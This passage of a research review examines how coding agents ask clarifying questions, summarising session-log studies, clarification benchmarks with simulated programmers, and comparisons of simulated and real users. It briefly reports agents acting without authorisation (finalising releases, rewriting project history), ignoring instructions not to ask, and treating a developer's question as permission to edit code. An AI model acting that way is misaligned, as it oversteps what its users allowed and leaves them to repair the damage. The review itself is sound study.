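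Changes to the model over time are a less likely explanation, because SWE-chat's rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026 and the two periods overlap. The definitions and the task mix probably account for most of the gap. Researchers could check this by applying Anthropic's categories to SWE-chat's open transcripts. Until they do, 3% is best read as the rate at which Claude Code opens a question dialog for this group of developers, and as a lower limit on how often it asks anything.

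A higher ask rate is not necessarily better, because Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, as Anthropic notes. Its list of reasons why people interrupt Claude gives some indirect evidence of questions the agent should have asked. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction that the agent hadn't requested. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

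The study also shows why programmers may be slow to answer. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so a new user tends to be at the keyboard when a question appears. New users turn these approvals off in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary, and the higher interruption rate supports that interpretation. Even so, someone who lets the agent run without approvals is more likely to be looking at something else when it stops to ask.

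### Misread requests and who repairs them

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, look more closely at what goes wrong, analysing 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. SWE-chat's first release supplied 5,785 of the sessions, so the two studies are not fully independent. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories from agents in code editors and the terminal.

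GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which the developer and the agent were visibly at odds, supporting each one with quotations from the conversation. A second pass discarded almost half of the 29,896 candidates, such as those where the model had flagged something the developer never complained about. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

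In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. Usually it had filled a gap in the request with a plausible choice that turned out to be wrong. One developer who asked for pagination wanted numbered pages but got a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled. Tang and colleagues attribute 44% of the misread requests to underspecified instructions like this one. That is about 1,900 episodes, or 12% of the total.

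Underspecified instructions also contributed to other kinds of failure and were a cause of 15% of episodes overall. By comparison, 36% of episodes happened because the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and asking the developer to repeat the instruction would not have helped. These percentages are fairly rough, because the two human annotators agreed on the causes of only 65% of episodes in a test sample, and the model could not determine a cause for 27% of all episodes.

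Some of the ignored instructions told agents not to ask for confirmation. The agents kept asking, sometimes after repeated complaints. For these developers, each question took time and was also annoying because they had already said they didn't want it. Some agents made the opposite mistake and treated a developer's question, or a request to discuss an idea, as permission to change the code.

Most episodes did little lasting damage. In 90.5% of them, the developer lost only effort and trust, and in another 8.4% the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. This suggests that *L* in the earlier inequality, the time needed to repair a wrong guess, is usually modest. That weakens the case for asking about every gap, but strengthens it for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as finalising a release or rewriting a project's history. Agents in this dataset did both without authorisation.

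Of the visible resolutions, 91.5% came after the developer explicitly pushed back, 5.5% came from the developer taking over the work, and 3.0% came from the agent correcting itself. These figures cover all kinds of failure, not only misread requests. The study's design largely guarantees the low rate of self-correction, because an episode entered the dataset only if the developer corrected or objected to something. Misreadings that the agent fixed before the developer noticed were not counted, so the figures don't show that agents almost never notice their own misreadings.

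The resolution figures also cover only the 9.3% of episodes that had a visible resolution. The share is low because people tend to report that something is broken but say nothing when it starts working. Others repair a mistake without mentioning it in the chat. In SWE-chat, only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into commits, mainly because people chose not to commit the rest. Deleting the agent's code is a clear response to a bad guess, but it leaves no message for researchers to classify.

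### Whether three questions in 100 turns are too few

The two studies of pushback differ by a factor of about eight in how much they find. Tang and colleagues report about five episodes for every 100 user turns in terminal sessions. Most of those sessions came from SWE-chat's first release, for which Baumann and colleagues had reported pushback in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues counted more strictly, leaving out doubtful cases and ordinary changes of direction, and one episode can include several objections, but the gap is still large.

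This makes it hard to tell whether agents ask too little. Tang and colleagues link 11% of the episodes in terminal sessions to underspecified instructions. If the same share applied to SWE-chat's 46% pushback rate, a question might have prevented an objection in about five turns in 100. Using the stricter count of episodes instead gives about 0.6 in 100. Claude Code's ask rate of about three in 100 lies between these estimates.

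The estimates are rough because they mix prompts with episodes and leave out mistakes that people fixed silently. They also assume the developer would have given a useful answer. Still, they show that the gap between 3% and 46% doesn't prove agents should ask far more often. Some agents probably ask too little on complex tasks and too much on simple ones, and an average over all turns would hide both problems.

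Underspecified instructions were a cause of 17.7% of episodes in code editors, compared with 11.2% in the terminal. Developers working in an editor may give shorter requests because they expect to steer the agent as they go. However, the editor and terminal sessions also involved different agents and tasks, so the difference may not be due to the software.

### Finding the replies in the logs

These studies count the agent's questions and the user's objections, but they don't match each question with its reply. SWE-chat's published results don't show how often users replied, how long their replies typically were, which options they chose or how quickly they answered. The four pushback labels don't provide this information either, because none is for answers to questions. If an agent asks in ordinary text which HTTP method to use and the user replies "POST, not GET", a model could easily label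 the answer a correction.

This gap affects both the study of logs and the simulated users that researchers already build from recorded sessions, as in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026). Anyone who instructs a simulator to answer in a few words needs evidence that real users do so, and SWE-chat's published figures don't provide it. The short messages behind the vague-requester label could equally be answers or commands such as "continue".

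The raw data could provide much of what is missing. SWE-chat's logs contain what tools return to the agent, which for the question dialog should include the user's choice, so the 8,601 dialog calls are a good place to start. Questions in ordinary text would take more work, because someone would have to find them and then decide whether the next prompt was an answer.

| Measure | Where to find it in the logs | Main difficulty |
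|---|---|---|
| Option chosen | The value returned by the question dialog | Separating a user's choice from one made automatically after a timeout |
| Length of the reply | Free text in the dialog, or the prompt after a question in ordinary text | The next prompt may be a new instruction, not an answer |
| Delay | The time between the question and the reply | The user may be thinking, or may have left the desk |
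| Refusal to answer | A dialog followed by an interruption or an unrelated prompt | The user may have objected to the task and not to the question |
| Usefulness | Pushback on the same point later in the session | The user may have fixed the code without saying so |

Instead of reading every exchange, researchers could take a simple random sample of 400 questions and estimate the share of each reply type with a margin of error of at most about five percentage points. The actual margin would be wider, because one user can contribute hundreds of similar replies and a single repository accounts for 16% of the sessions. Limiting the number of questions taken from each user would help. Two people should also label the replies independently, since whether a reply means "you decide" or "I don't know" often depends on the conversation before it.

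The same data could give a first estimate of *q*, the chance that a guess would have been wrong. When an agent marks an option as recommended, it would presumably have chosen that option without asking, so the share of users who choose something else is an estimate of *q*. This estimate would probably be too low, because some people accept a recommendation without much thought. It would also apply only to the gaps that the agent noticed.

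Failure to reply is the hardest response to measure this way. SWE-chat includes a session only if the developer commits some of the work from it. If an agent asks about cache expiry and the developer abandons the task, the dataset omits the session. Any reply rate calculated from SWE-chat would therefore be too high, and the error would be largest for questions that made people give up. The companies that run the agents could avoid this problem by counting the questions after which a user never returned.

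## Benchmarks in which a language model plays the programmer

Clarification benchmarks let researchers match each question with its reply, unlike the published studies of session logs. The five benchmarks below generate each conversation instead of replaying a recorded one, and each starts from a task that is already fully specified.

### From a finished task to an incomplete request

One exercise in *ClarEval* shows how this works. The benchmark contains 2,250 incomplete requests, made by rewriting 750 programming exercises in three ways each.

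1. The researchers take a complete task. This one asks for the shortest palindrome (a text that reads the same backwards) that starts with a given string. For "ABC", the answer is "ABCBA".
2. They remove details. GPT-4o rewrites the task as "Write a function that finds a palindrome using the given string."
3. They store what they removed. The model compares the two versions and lists the missing facts, which here are that the palindrome must be the shortest possible and must start with the string.
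4. The assistant receives the short version and can ask questions. The simulator answers from the stored list.
5. The researchers run the original tests on the finished program. An assistant that guesses may add the reversed string to the end and return "ABCCBA", which is a palindrome but fails the test.

Removing the right details from a request is difficult. In one problem, *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deletes only the sample that shows "ABC" becoming "ABCBA" and keeps the instruction to find a shortest palindrome. A model that returns "ABCCBA" counts as having failed to clarify, although it could have avoided the mistake by reading the request more carefully. Some failures in these benchmarks are probably ordinary coding errors of this kind.

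### Bug reports with the details removed

Ambig-SWE applies the same method to real software projects. Vijayvargiya and colleagues started with 500 GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects, each with tests for the correct change. They used GPT-4o to replace every issue with a summary meant to be too abstract for an agent to solve. The summaries contain about 18% of the original words. Vague issues written by real users tend to include more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the fault. The researchers couldn't use those issues because there is no verified complete version of them from which to answer questions.

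Each agent worked under three conditions:

- Full: the agent received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and could not ask questions.
- Hidden: the agent received only the summary and could not ask questions.
- Interaction: the agent received the summary and an instruction to ask for the missing details, in at most three exchanges. GPT-4o played the person who reported the issue, with access to the original text, the discussion and the names of the files to change.

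Asking questions improved the success rate of all six models, by up to 74% compared with the Hidden condition. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The exact figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are uncertain because the paper gives its success rate with questions as 41.8% in one passage, but a table implies about 62%. Claude Sonnet 4 also took more steps when it asked questions, averaging 75 compared with 65 without.

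The simulated user could name the files that needed changing, but people who report bugs often don't know which file contains the bug. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of the issues when it obtained the file names and 37.9% when it didn't. The agent chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may differ in difficulty.

In the Interaction condition, the agent is told that information is missing, so the condition does not test whether it would notice. A separate experiment randomly gave agents either the full issue or the summary and let them ask questions if they chose. The table shows how often they asked under a neutral instruction and under one that strongly encouraged questions. A good agent would ask about nearly every summary and almost no full issues.

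| Model | Summaries, neutral | Full issues, neutral | Summaries, encouraged | Full issues, encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about almost everything and DeepSeek about almost nothing, while Qwen never asked. Only the two Claude Sonnet models distinguished the summaries from the full issues fairly well. All six models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because a three-line summary is easier to tell from a full bug report than a request that lacks one detail.

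The models also differed in what they asked. When a summary described a method that mishandled byte strings, Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method failed and what input should have worked, and got the method's name. On another issue, Llama asked about known workarounds and got "I don't have that information". Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there, averaging four questions per issue. Qwen averaged six but got only slightly more information, measured by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of the text. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that a user probably wouldn't know.

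*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) turns the same 500 issues into conversations that begin with a casual request. A language model paraphrased each issue's title, and a second prompt removed any detail that might let an agent avoid dialogue. The researchers checked every request by hand and changed 13%. Their simulator, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, is given a name, a persona and the original issue, but not the developers' comments. Before sending a reply, it checks the draft for invented facts or claims to have run code, and rewrites it if necessary. Human reviewers found no such faults in 97.5% of dialogues, compared with 82.5% without the check. These results are evidence that the replies are faithful to the issue, but they don't show whether a programmer would have given the same replies.

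To find out how much the replies mattered, King and Flanigan repeated 50 of the tasks with a user who was unavailable after the opening request. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 68% to 40%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 44%. The replies helped, but both models still solved at least 40% of the issues from a vague request and the code, so a model can sometimes work out details that a benchmark leaves out of the request.

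GPT-5-mini solved 34.3% of all 500 issues in a standard agent and 54.2% in one designed to ask questions. It solved the most, 58.8%, in King and Flanigan's own agent, which lists the facts it needs, such as the expected and actual behaviour, and marks each as unknown until the user supplies it.

More questions did not always help. On one issue that needed less than 15 minutes of work, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions, and the simulated user answered only two. GPT-5 never followed up on how to handle invalid input and wrote code that ignored it, but the user wanted it to raise an error.

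### Scoring the questions

Passing the tests doesn't show whether an assistant asked good questions or guessed well, so some benchmarks also score the questions. Fang and colleagues took 419 problems from a collection of programming exercises, and two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each. For every deletion, they recorded the question an assistant should ask and its answer. In each of up to six rounds, the assistant must either ask one question or write the program. If GPT-4o judges that the question matches a recorded one, the assistant gets the recorded answer. Otherwise, it is told that there is no ambiguity on that point.

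Their main measure, the turn-discounted key question rate, rewards assistants for asking the recorded questions early. Let *hᵢ* be 1 if question *i* uncovers a new gap and 0 if it doesn't. A dialogue with *n* questions then earns

Σ *hᵢ* / log₂(*i* + 1), summed from *i* = 1 to *n*,

and the rate is this total divided by the best total possible. Suppose a request has two gaps, and the assistant wastes its first question before asking about both. It earns 0.63 + 0.50 = 1.13 out of a possible 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, which gives a score of 0.69.

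This measure calculates the best possible total for only as many questions as the assistant asked, so an assistant that finds one of three gaps and then stops scores a perfect 1. A second measure partly corrects for this by lowering the score when an assistant uses more or fewer rounds than the task needs.

Scores on the main measure were low, with DeepSeek-V3.2 highest at 0.30 and GPT-5 at 0.21. Requests had about 1.6 gaps on average, but GPT-5 asked only 0.7 questions per request and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. When a request had two gaps, no model found both more than 8% of the time. GPT-5 passed the tests on 52.5% of the complete requests but only 41.1% of the incomplete ones, even though it could ask questions.

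*ClarEval* reports much better results. An agent called GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing constraints, on average by the second turn. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% and Qwen2.5-Coder 64%. The benchmark instructs assistants not to guess and lets them ask several questions in one turn, which probably explains part of the difference. Some requests are also obviously vague, such as an instruction to "process" a list of integers.

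Counting turns favours assistants that put all their questions in one message, as GPT5-Coder tends to do. But a person may not find six questions at once any easier than two rounds of three. Many questions at once overwhelmed Aporia's pilot users.

The *ClarEval* simulator is a lookup table that matches keywords in the question to prepared answers. If nothing matches, it replies "I don't have specific requirements for that; please follow standard best practices." In a check of 200 turns, the keywords failed to match 5 of the 89 valid questions, so the simulator gave this default reply even though it had a relevant requirement.

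### Questions whose answers change the program

An assistant can find more of the recorded questions by asking about everything. *CONTRA* describes a way to ask more of the useful questions without adding many useless ones, and tests it on the 419 tasks above. The method first has a model generate a long list of questions, then drops any that are irrelevant or already answered in the request. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers, generates three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, at least two of the three programs for one answer produce the same output and at least two for the other answer agree on a different output.

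For the palindrome task, "Must it be the shortest?" would pass. Given "ABC", programs written for "yes" would return "ABCBA", and some written for "no" could well all return "ABCCBA". A question about what to name a variable would fail, because the name doesn't affect the output. The assistant then chooses from the questions that pass one at a time, taking earlier answers into account, and can ask up to five.

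The table compares this method with instructing the model to ask when something is unclear. Precision is the share of the model's questions that uncovered a new gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asked about.

| Model | Precision, simple instruction | Recall, simple instruction | Precision, *CONTRA* | Recall, *CONTRA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 15% | 50% | 37% |
| Grok 4.5 | 42% | 16% | 37% | 37% |
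| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 32% | 59% | 44% |

The method found many more gaps but barely improved the programs. GPT-5.5 asked about more than twice as many of the gaps, yet its pass rate rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Gemini's rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. The models may have guessed many of the missing details correctly without asking. Fang and colleagues also warn that models may have seen the original problems, which are public, in training. The share of recorded questions an assistant asks is therefore a poor guide to how much those questions help.

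Comparing outputs also works less well for some decisions. In the caching example, a five-minute expiry and a one-hour expiry return the same user record unless the test changes the record and then lets time pass. Automatically generated inputs could easily miss this difference, and the assistant would then discard one of the most important questions.

The researchers also built a plugin for Claude Code that lists decisions for the programmer after the agent has written the code. On 40 small tasks, it listed 262 decisions, 116 of which did not appear in the agent's own account of its work. The plugin could suit programmers who prefer to see code first, but the evaluation did not test whether programmers would read or respond to the list.

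### From one sentence to a whole application

A request for a new application leaves almost everything unspecified, whereas contest problems and bug reports have only a few gaps. ReqClarifyBench (Chen and colleagues, October 2026) contains 341 requests for games, small applications and websites. The researchers took each project from an existing benchmark and had a language model reconstruct a detailed requirements document from the project's descriptions, scoring criteria, code and tests. They then reduced the document to a one-sentence request. The assistant can question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds before it writes its own requirements document.

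GPT-5.6 Sol plays the user in the three styles drawn from SWE-chat. Two people who read the conversations without knowing the assigned style identified it correctly 95.8% of the time. The styles are therefore distinct, but this doesn't show that the simulated user behaves like the developers in SWE-chat.

The models whose questions most often uncovered requirements did not write the best documents. One in three of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions uncovered at least one requirement, compared with 28% for Claude Opus 5 and 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The document score gives one point for each requirement covered, subtracts one for each requirement contradicted, and divides by the total number of requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 0.73, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 0.58, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36.

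This is partly because Gemini stopped early, while GPT-5.6 Sol kept going for 14 or 15 rounds with the vague user. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the best documents when it couldn't ask questions, so its high score partly reflects good guesses. It may also have had an advantage because the same model played the user.

Answers improved every model's documents, raising the average score from 0.21 to 0.49. Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol build the software from three starting points.

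| Type of software | One-sentence request | Document written without asking | Document written after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Small applications | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Websites | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Writing the requirements down helped, and asking about them helped more. However, the simulated user drew partly on the scoring criteria and tests, so its answers could reveal to the assistant what would score well. The human answers collected by Mu and colleagues had a similar problem. A real client wouldn't have the criteria and tests to draw on, so the gain from asking one questions would probably be smaller.

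### What the simulated programmers are allowed to do

The benchmarks differ in how the simulated user treats a question it can't answer, and in what the assistant loses by asking.

| Benchmark | If the answer isn't stored | Can the user refuse or ignore a question? | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | Replies "I don't have that information" | Not if the question is relevant | At most three exchanges; no penalty in the success rate |
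| Dialogue-SWEBench (King and Flanigan) | Writes a reply and checks it for invented facts | It can leave some questions in a list unanswered | One of the agent's 100 steps; no penalty in the success rate |
| ClarifyCodeBench (Fang and colleagues), also used by *CONTRA* | Says there is no ambiguity on that point | No | Wasted questions lower the question scores but not the pass rate |
| *ClarEval* | Says to follow standard best practices | No | Later answers lower the efficiency score; at most five turns |
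| ReqClarifyBench (Chen and colleagues) | Replies in its assigned style | It can be vague, but it keeps replying | Wasted questions lower the share of useful ones; at most 20 rounds |

None of these rules makes the simulated user less willing to answer as the assistant asks more questions. The fixed replies can also mislead the assistant. When asked about cache failure, a programmer who hasn't thought about it might say "good question, I'm not sure", but the ClarifyCodeBench simulator would reply that there was nothing to clarify. The assistant would then have no reason to explain the risk or suggest an option.

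Such simple rules make the results repeatable and let researchers separate the skill of asking from the skill of programming. Fang and colleagues, for instance, gave models all the recorded questions and answers in advance. The models then did almost as well as they did with the complete request, so their main weakness was in asking the questions, not in using the answers.

A high score therefore shows that an assistant can extract a hidden specification from a user who keeps answering, but not that a real programmer would keep answering. On Dialogue-SWEBench, the agent designed to ask questions solved 54.6% of issues with GPT-5 and 54.2% with GPT-5-mini, but it took an average of 17.1 dialogue turns with GPT-5 and only 4.5 with GPT-5-mini. If each turn took one minute of a programmer's time, GPT-5 would need nearly 13 more minutes per issue and still rank slightly higher on success rate.

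## Direct comparisons of simulated and real users

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulated and real users, both in how they behave and in the results an assistant gets with them. To measure it directly, researchers have to give people and simulators the same tasks and the same assistant. The largest study of this kind is about customer service, not coding. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an agent for help with tasks such as changing a flight booking or returning a purchase. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in its 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

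### How simulated customers write

The researchers compared the customers' messages on four dimensions:

- Communication style covers politeness and the length of messages.
- Information pattern covers how much the customer gives away per message, and how much of it comes in the first two messages.
- Clarification covers how often the customer sounds unsure or certain, asks a question, or challenges the agent.
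- Error reaction covers how often the customer shows frustration, accuses the agent, or tries a different approach.

The table gives some of the larger gaps. UserLM-8B is a small model fine-tuned to imitate users.

| Measure | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
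| Messages that sound unsure | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that sound certain | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

For each measure, a simulator with value *M* and people with value *H* get a similarity score of

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

About 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, which gives GPT-4o a score of about 7 out of 100 on that measure. Zhou, Sun and colleagues averaged such scores within each dimension, then combined the averages with two other scores for how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings matched between simulated and real customers. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people, with a combined score of 76.0 out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside the GPT family, more capable models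 were not reliably better at playing customers.

The measures are crude because software counted words and patterns, so an angry word counted as an error reaction even if the agent had made no error. The human baseline may also be too cooperative, because a language model discarded conversations in which the participant hadn't played the role well enough. Some screening was necessary with paid online workers, but it probably also removed some of the least helpful replies.

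Telling a simulator to be more difficult is not enough to close the gap. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But messages that sounded unsure rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one small test of one prompt, but it is a reason for caution about coding benchmarks that simulate vague or impatient programmers by instruction alone.

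### Success rates with people and with simulators

The agent completed 63.6% of the customer-service tasks when the users were people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%, so a benchmark built on them would overstate the agent's ability. The agent did worse with four models fine-tuned for role-play or user simulation than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, so a lower success rate does not necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

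Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users made some of τ-bench's retail tasks look too hard for the agent and others too easy. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five, which made the simulated average 50% by design. With participants in the United States as customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. This is close to the simulated average, but the results differed more at individual levels of difficulty. With human customers, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and in only 39.0% of attempts at those that had succeeded in three out of five.

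The first mismatch may come partly from how the tasks were chosen. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about one time in three, so some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed by chance. Chance is less likely to explain the second mismatch. GPT-4o averaged 68% across all 115 retail tasks, so tasks that scored 60% in five runs would, if anything, tend to score slightly higher when run again.

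The agent's success rate on the 115 tasks also varied from 67.0% to 75.9% when Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second, so a single simulator can represent some users much better than others.

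These figures don't carry over directly to coding. A customer-service agent can't look up an order until the customer says who they are, but a coding agent can sometimes manage without a reply, as King and Flanigan found when they made the user unavailable. Unhelpful replies may therefore lower a coding agent's success rate less.

### Recorded programmers with a new agent

Researchers can use recordings of real programmers to compare replies in coding, but they can't simply send the old messages to a new agent. A message like "don't commit yet" makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore turned 109 recorded sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat, into tasks with a simulated user. The simulator receives an account of what the original user wanted and the situations in which they stepped in. After each agent turn, it stays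 silent or sends a message, which can be a question, a redirection, a new requirement, or a request to check something outside the conversation.

Four annotators tested the simulator by looking at pairs of sessions and picking the one they thought came from the real user. They chose the simulated session in 46% of 312 judgments (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Guessing would give 50%, so Wu and colleagues conclude that people generally can't tell the two apart. The interval is also consistent with a modest ability to do so. It is probably too narrow, because the judgments covered only 52 tasks and many therefore concerned the same original user.

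The simulator is worse at conveying what the user wanted. For six of the seven agents tested, its messages covered 72–74% of the original requests, on a weighted count, and 66–72% of its guidance stayed within the original scope. Some omissions are harmless, since a new agent may do the work without being asked. But an annotator comparing two natural-sounding conversations cannot easily tell that one of them is missing a request.

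### A terse colleague

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) built one demanding simulated user for *SWE-INTERACT* rather than imitating particular people. They based it on SWE-chat's expert nitpickers and instructed it to write short, casual messages and add requirements one at a time. Unlike most simulated programmers, it can search the project's files and inspect the agent's changes. The agent contacts it through a tool for asking the user questions.

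The researchers ran 75 tasks with complete instructions, with this user, and with a neutral simulator that explains the requirements when the agent asks. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Complete instructions | Neutral simulator | Terse colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
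| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

For the strongest models, most of the fall came from having to obtain the requirements through conversation at all. GPT 5.5 scored another four points lower with the terse colleague, a difference of only three tasks. The terse colleague had a much larger effect on the length of the conversation, which nearly doubled for every model except Kimi K2.6. Kimi usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could raise the remaining requirements.

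The simulator caused some of the failures. When GPT 5.5 labelled the reasons for 287 failed attempts, about 12% of the labels were for a requirement the simulated user had never mentioned. Raghavendra and colleagues describe their user as more realistic than the neutral one. Their evidence is that they modelled it on real messages and that one conversation resembles a SWE-chat session. They did not measure how closely its replies match those of real people, so it may be harder to work with without being more realistic.

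### Reproducing a programmer's next message

*SWE-WhatIf* compares simulated replies with the real ones. Its simulator reads a recorded session and lists the outcomes the user wanted, the criteria they used to judge each one, and the conditions that led them to raise it. After each agent turn, the simulator checks these criteria and conditions, updates its list, and writes a message in the recorded user's style. In one recorded session, the user asked for a short hint in a command-line tool only after a code review had suggested it. In a replay where the new agent's review didn't suggest the hint, the simulated user never asked for it.

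For each of 569 user replies from 89 sessions, the researchers gave each simulator the conversation up to that reply and asked it for the next message. A language model rated the message's similarity to the real one, in content and style, from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the result to 0–100. The four simulators included a plain one that knew the user's goals but had no persona, and a version of the terse colleague that received the goals from the recording.

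| Simulator | Similarity of one reply | Similarity of three replies in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 26.3 | 24.8 |
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 |

On the original scale, 53.2 is about 3.1 out of 5, and the lead over the next simulator is less than a tenth of a point. The test was also easier than predicting what a new programmer would say, because all four simulators worked from material extracted from the whole session, including the replies they were supposed to reproduce. The prompt for SWE-Together's simulator contained the user's later messages word for word. The scores therefore measure how well a simulator can choose and phrase a message it has already been given information about. There is also no human baseline, such as how similar two replies would be if the same person answered twice.

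The researchers also looked for four kinds of simulator error in conversations with a new agent. The table shows the share of conversations in which a language model labelled at least one message as having such an error.

| Simulator | Raises a request too early | Asks for work the user never wanted | Lets the agent continue where the user stepped in | Leaves out a request that still applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
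| Goal-prompted | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

The most striking figure is the 96.1% for SWE-Together, because annotators had struggled to tell its simulated users from real ones. When the new agent did something that wasn't in the recording, this simulator often had no suitable message and told the agent to carry on. The contrast suggests that passive replies can easily pass for human, although the annotators saw different conversations, in which a different model played the user.

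A simulated user's failure to object matters if the simulator is meant to tell good agents from bad ones. The researchers had one agent repeat actions that the original user had complained about, and another avoid them. They scored each agent on the work it completed and the number of messages the user had to send. With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided those actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. With the other three simulators, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which was not reliably better than chance.

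### Sixteen programmers and their simulated selves

Sixteen users of coding agents also judged simulations of themselves. Each supplied a recorded session and read up to three turns between their simulated self and each of three agents. They marked 49% of the simulations' replies as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Thirteen agreed that their simulation worded messages as they would, and thirteen agreed that it made requests and reacted to the agent as they would. Five found it too formal or wordy, and three said it kept insisting on a point that they would have dropped.

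This is the most direct evidence that simulated programmers can resemble particular people, but the participants were judging replies to situations they hadn't been in. Someone may well accept a sensible reply in their own style, even if they would have typed something else at the time. The researchers could have checked for this by mixing in replies from another participant's simulator. If people had also marked many of those as sounding like them, the 49% would be weaker evidence.

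The replays may be useful even if some of the replies are wrong. After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 participants changed how they ranked the agents, and 12 concluded that a smaller and cheaper model was enough for their session. The researchers also ranked five models by replaying 58 sessions and compared the result with a public ranking based on real users' coding sessions. The two rankings disagreed on the order of one of the ten pairs of models. SWE-Together's published ranking disagreed with the public one on two pairs. With only five models, this difference is weak evidence that either simulator is better.

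### Ten deliberate faults

If annotators can miss a bad simulator, automatic checks may miss it too. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this by damaging a simulator on purpose. The researchers, from UCLA and the evaluation company Arena, started with real sessions in which people worked with an agent to make web apps, games, designs and automated workflows. This is only partly coding, and many of the users were not programmers. The faults made the simulated user do one of the following:

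- favour one agent over the others
- stay dissatisfied even when the agent met the requirements
- approve broken work
- stop too early
- state all the requirements at the start
- pursue a different goal
- forget the requirements
- write in a different style
- switch to another language
- diagnose and fix bugs for the agent

They then applied the measures from three earlier studies, counting a fault as caught if at least one score in a set reliably fell. The measures from SimulatorArena, which compares simulated messages with real ones, and those from SWE-Together each caught six of the ten faults. Those from VISTA, which checks whether the simulator follows its description of the user, caught five. All three sets missed the simulated user who favoured one agent, although this fault changed how the agents ranked. When the researchers combined the scores within each set, simulated users who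 approved broken work scored higher than those without a fault.

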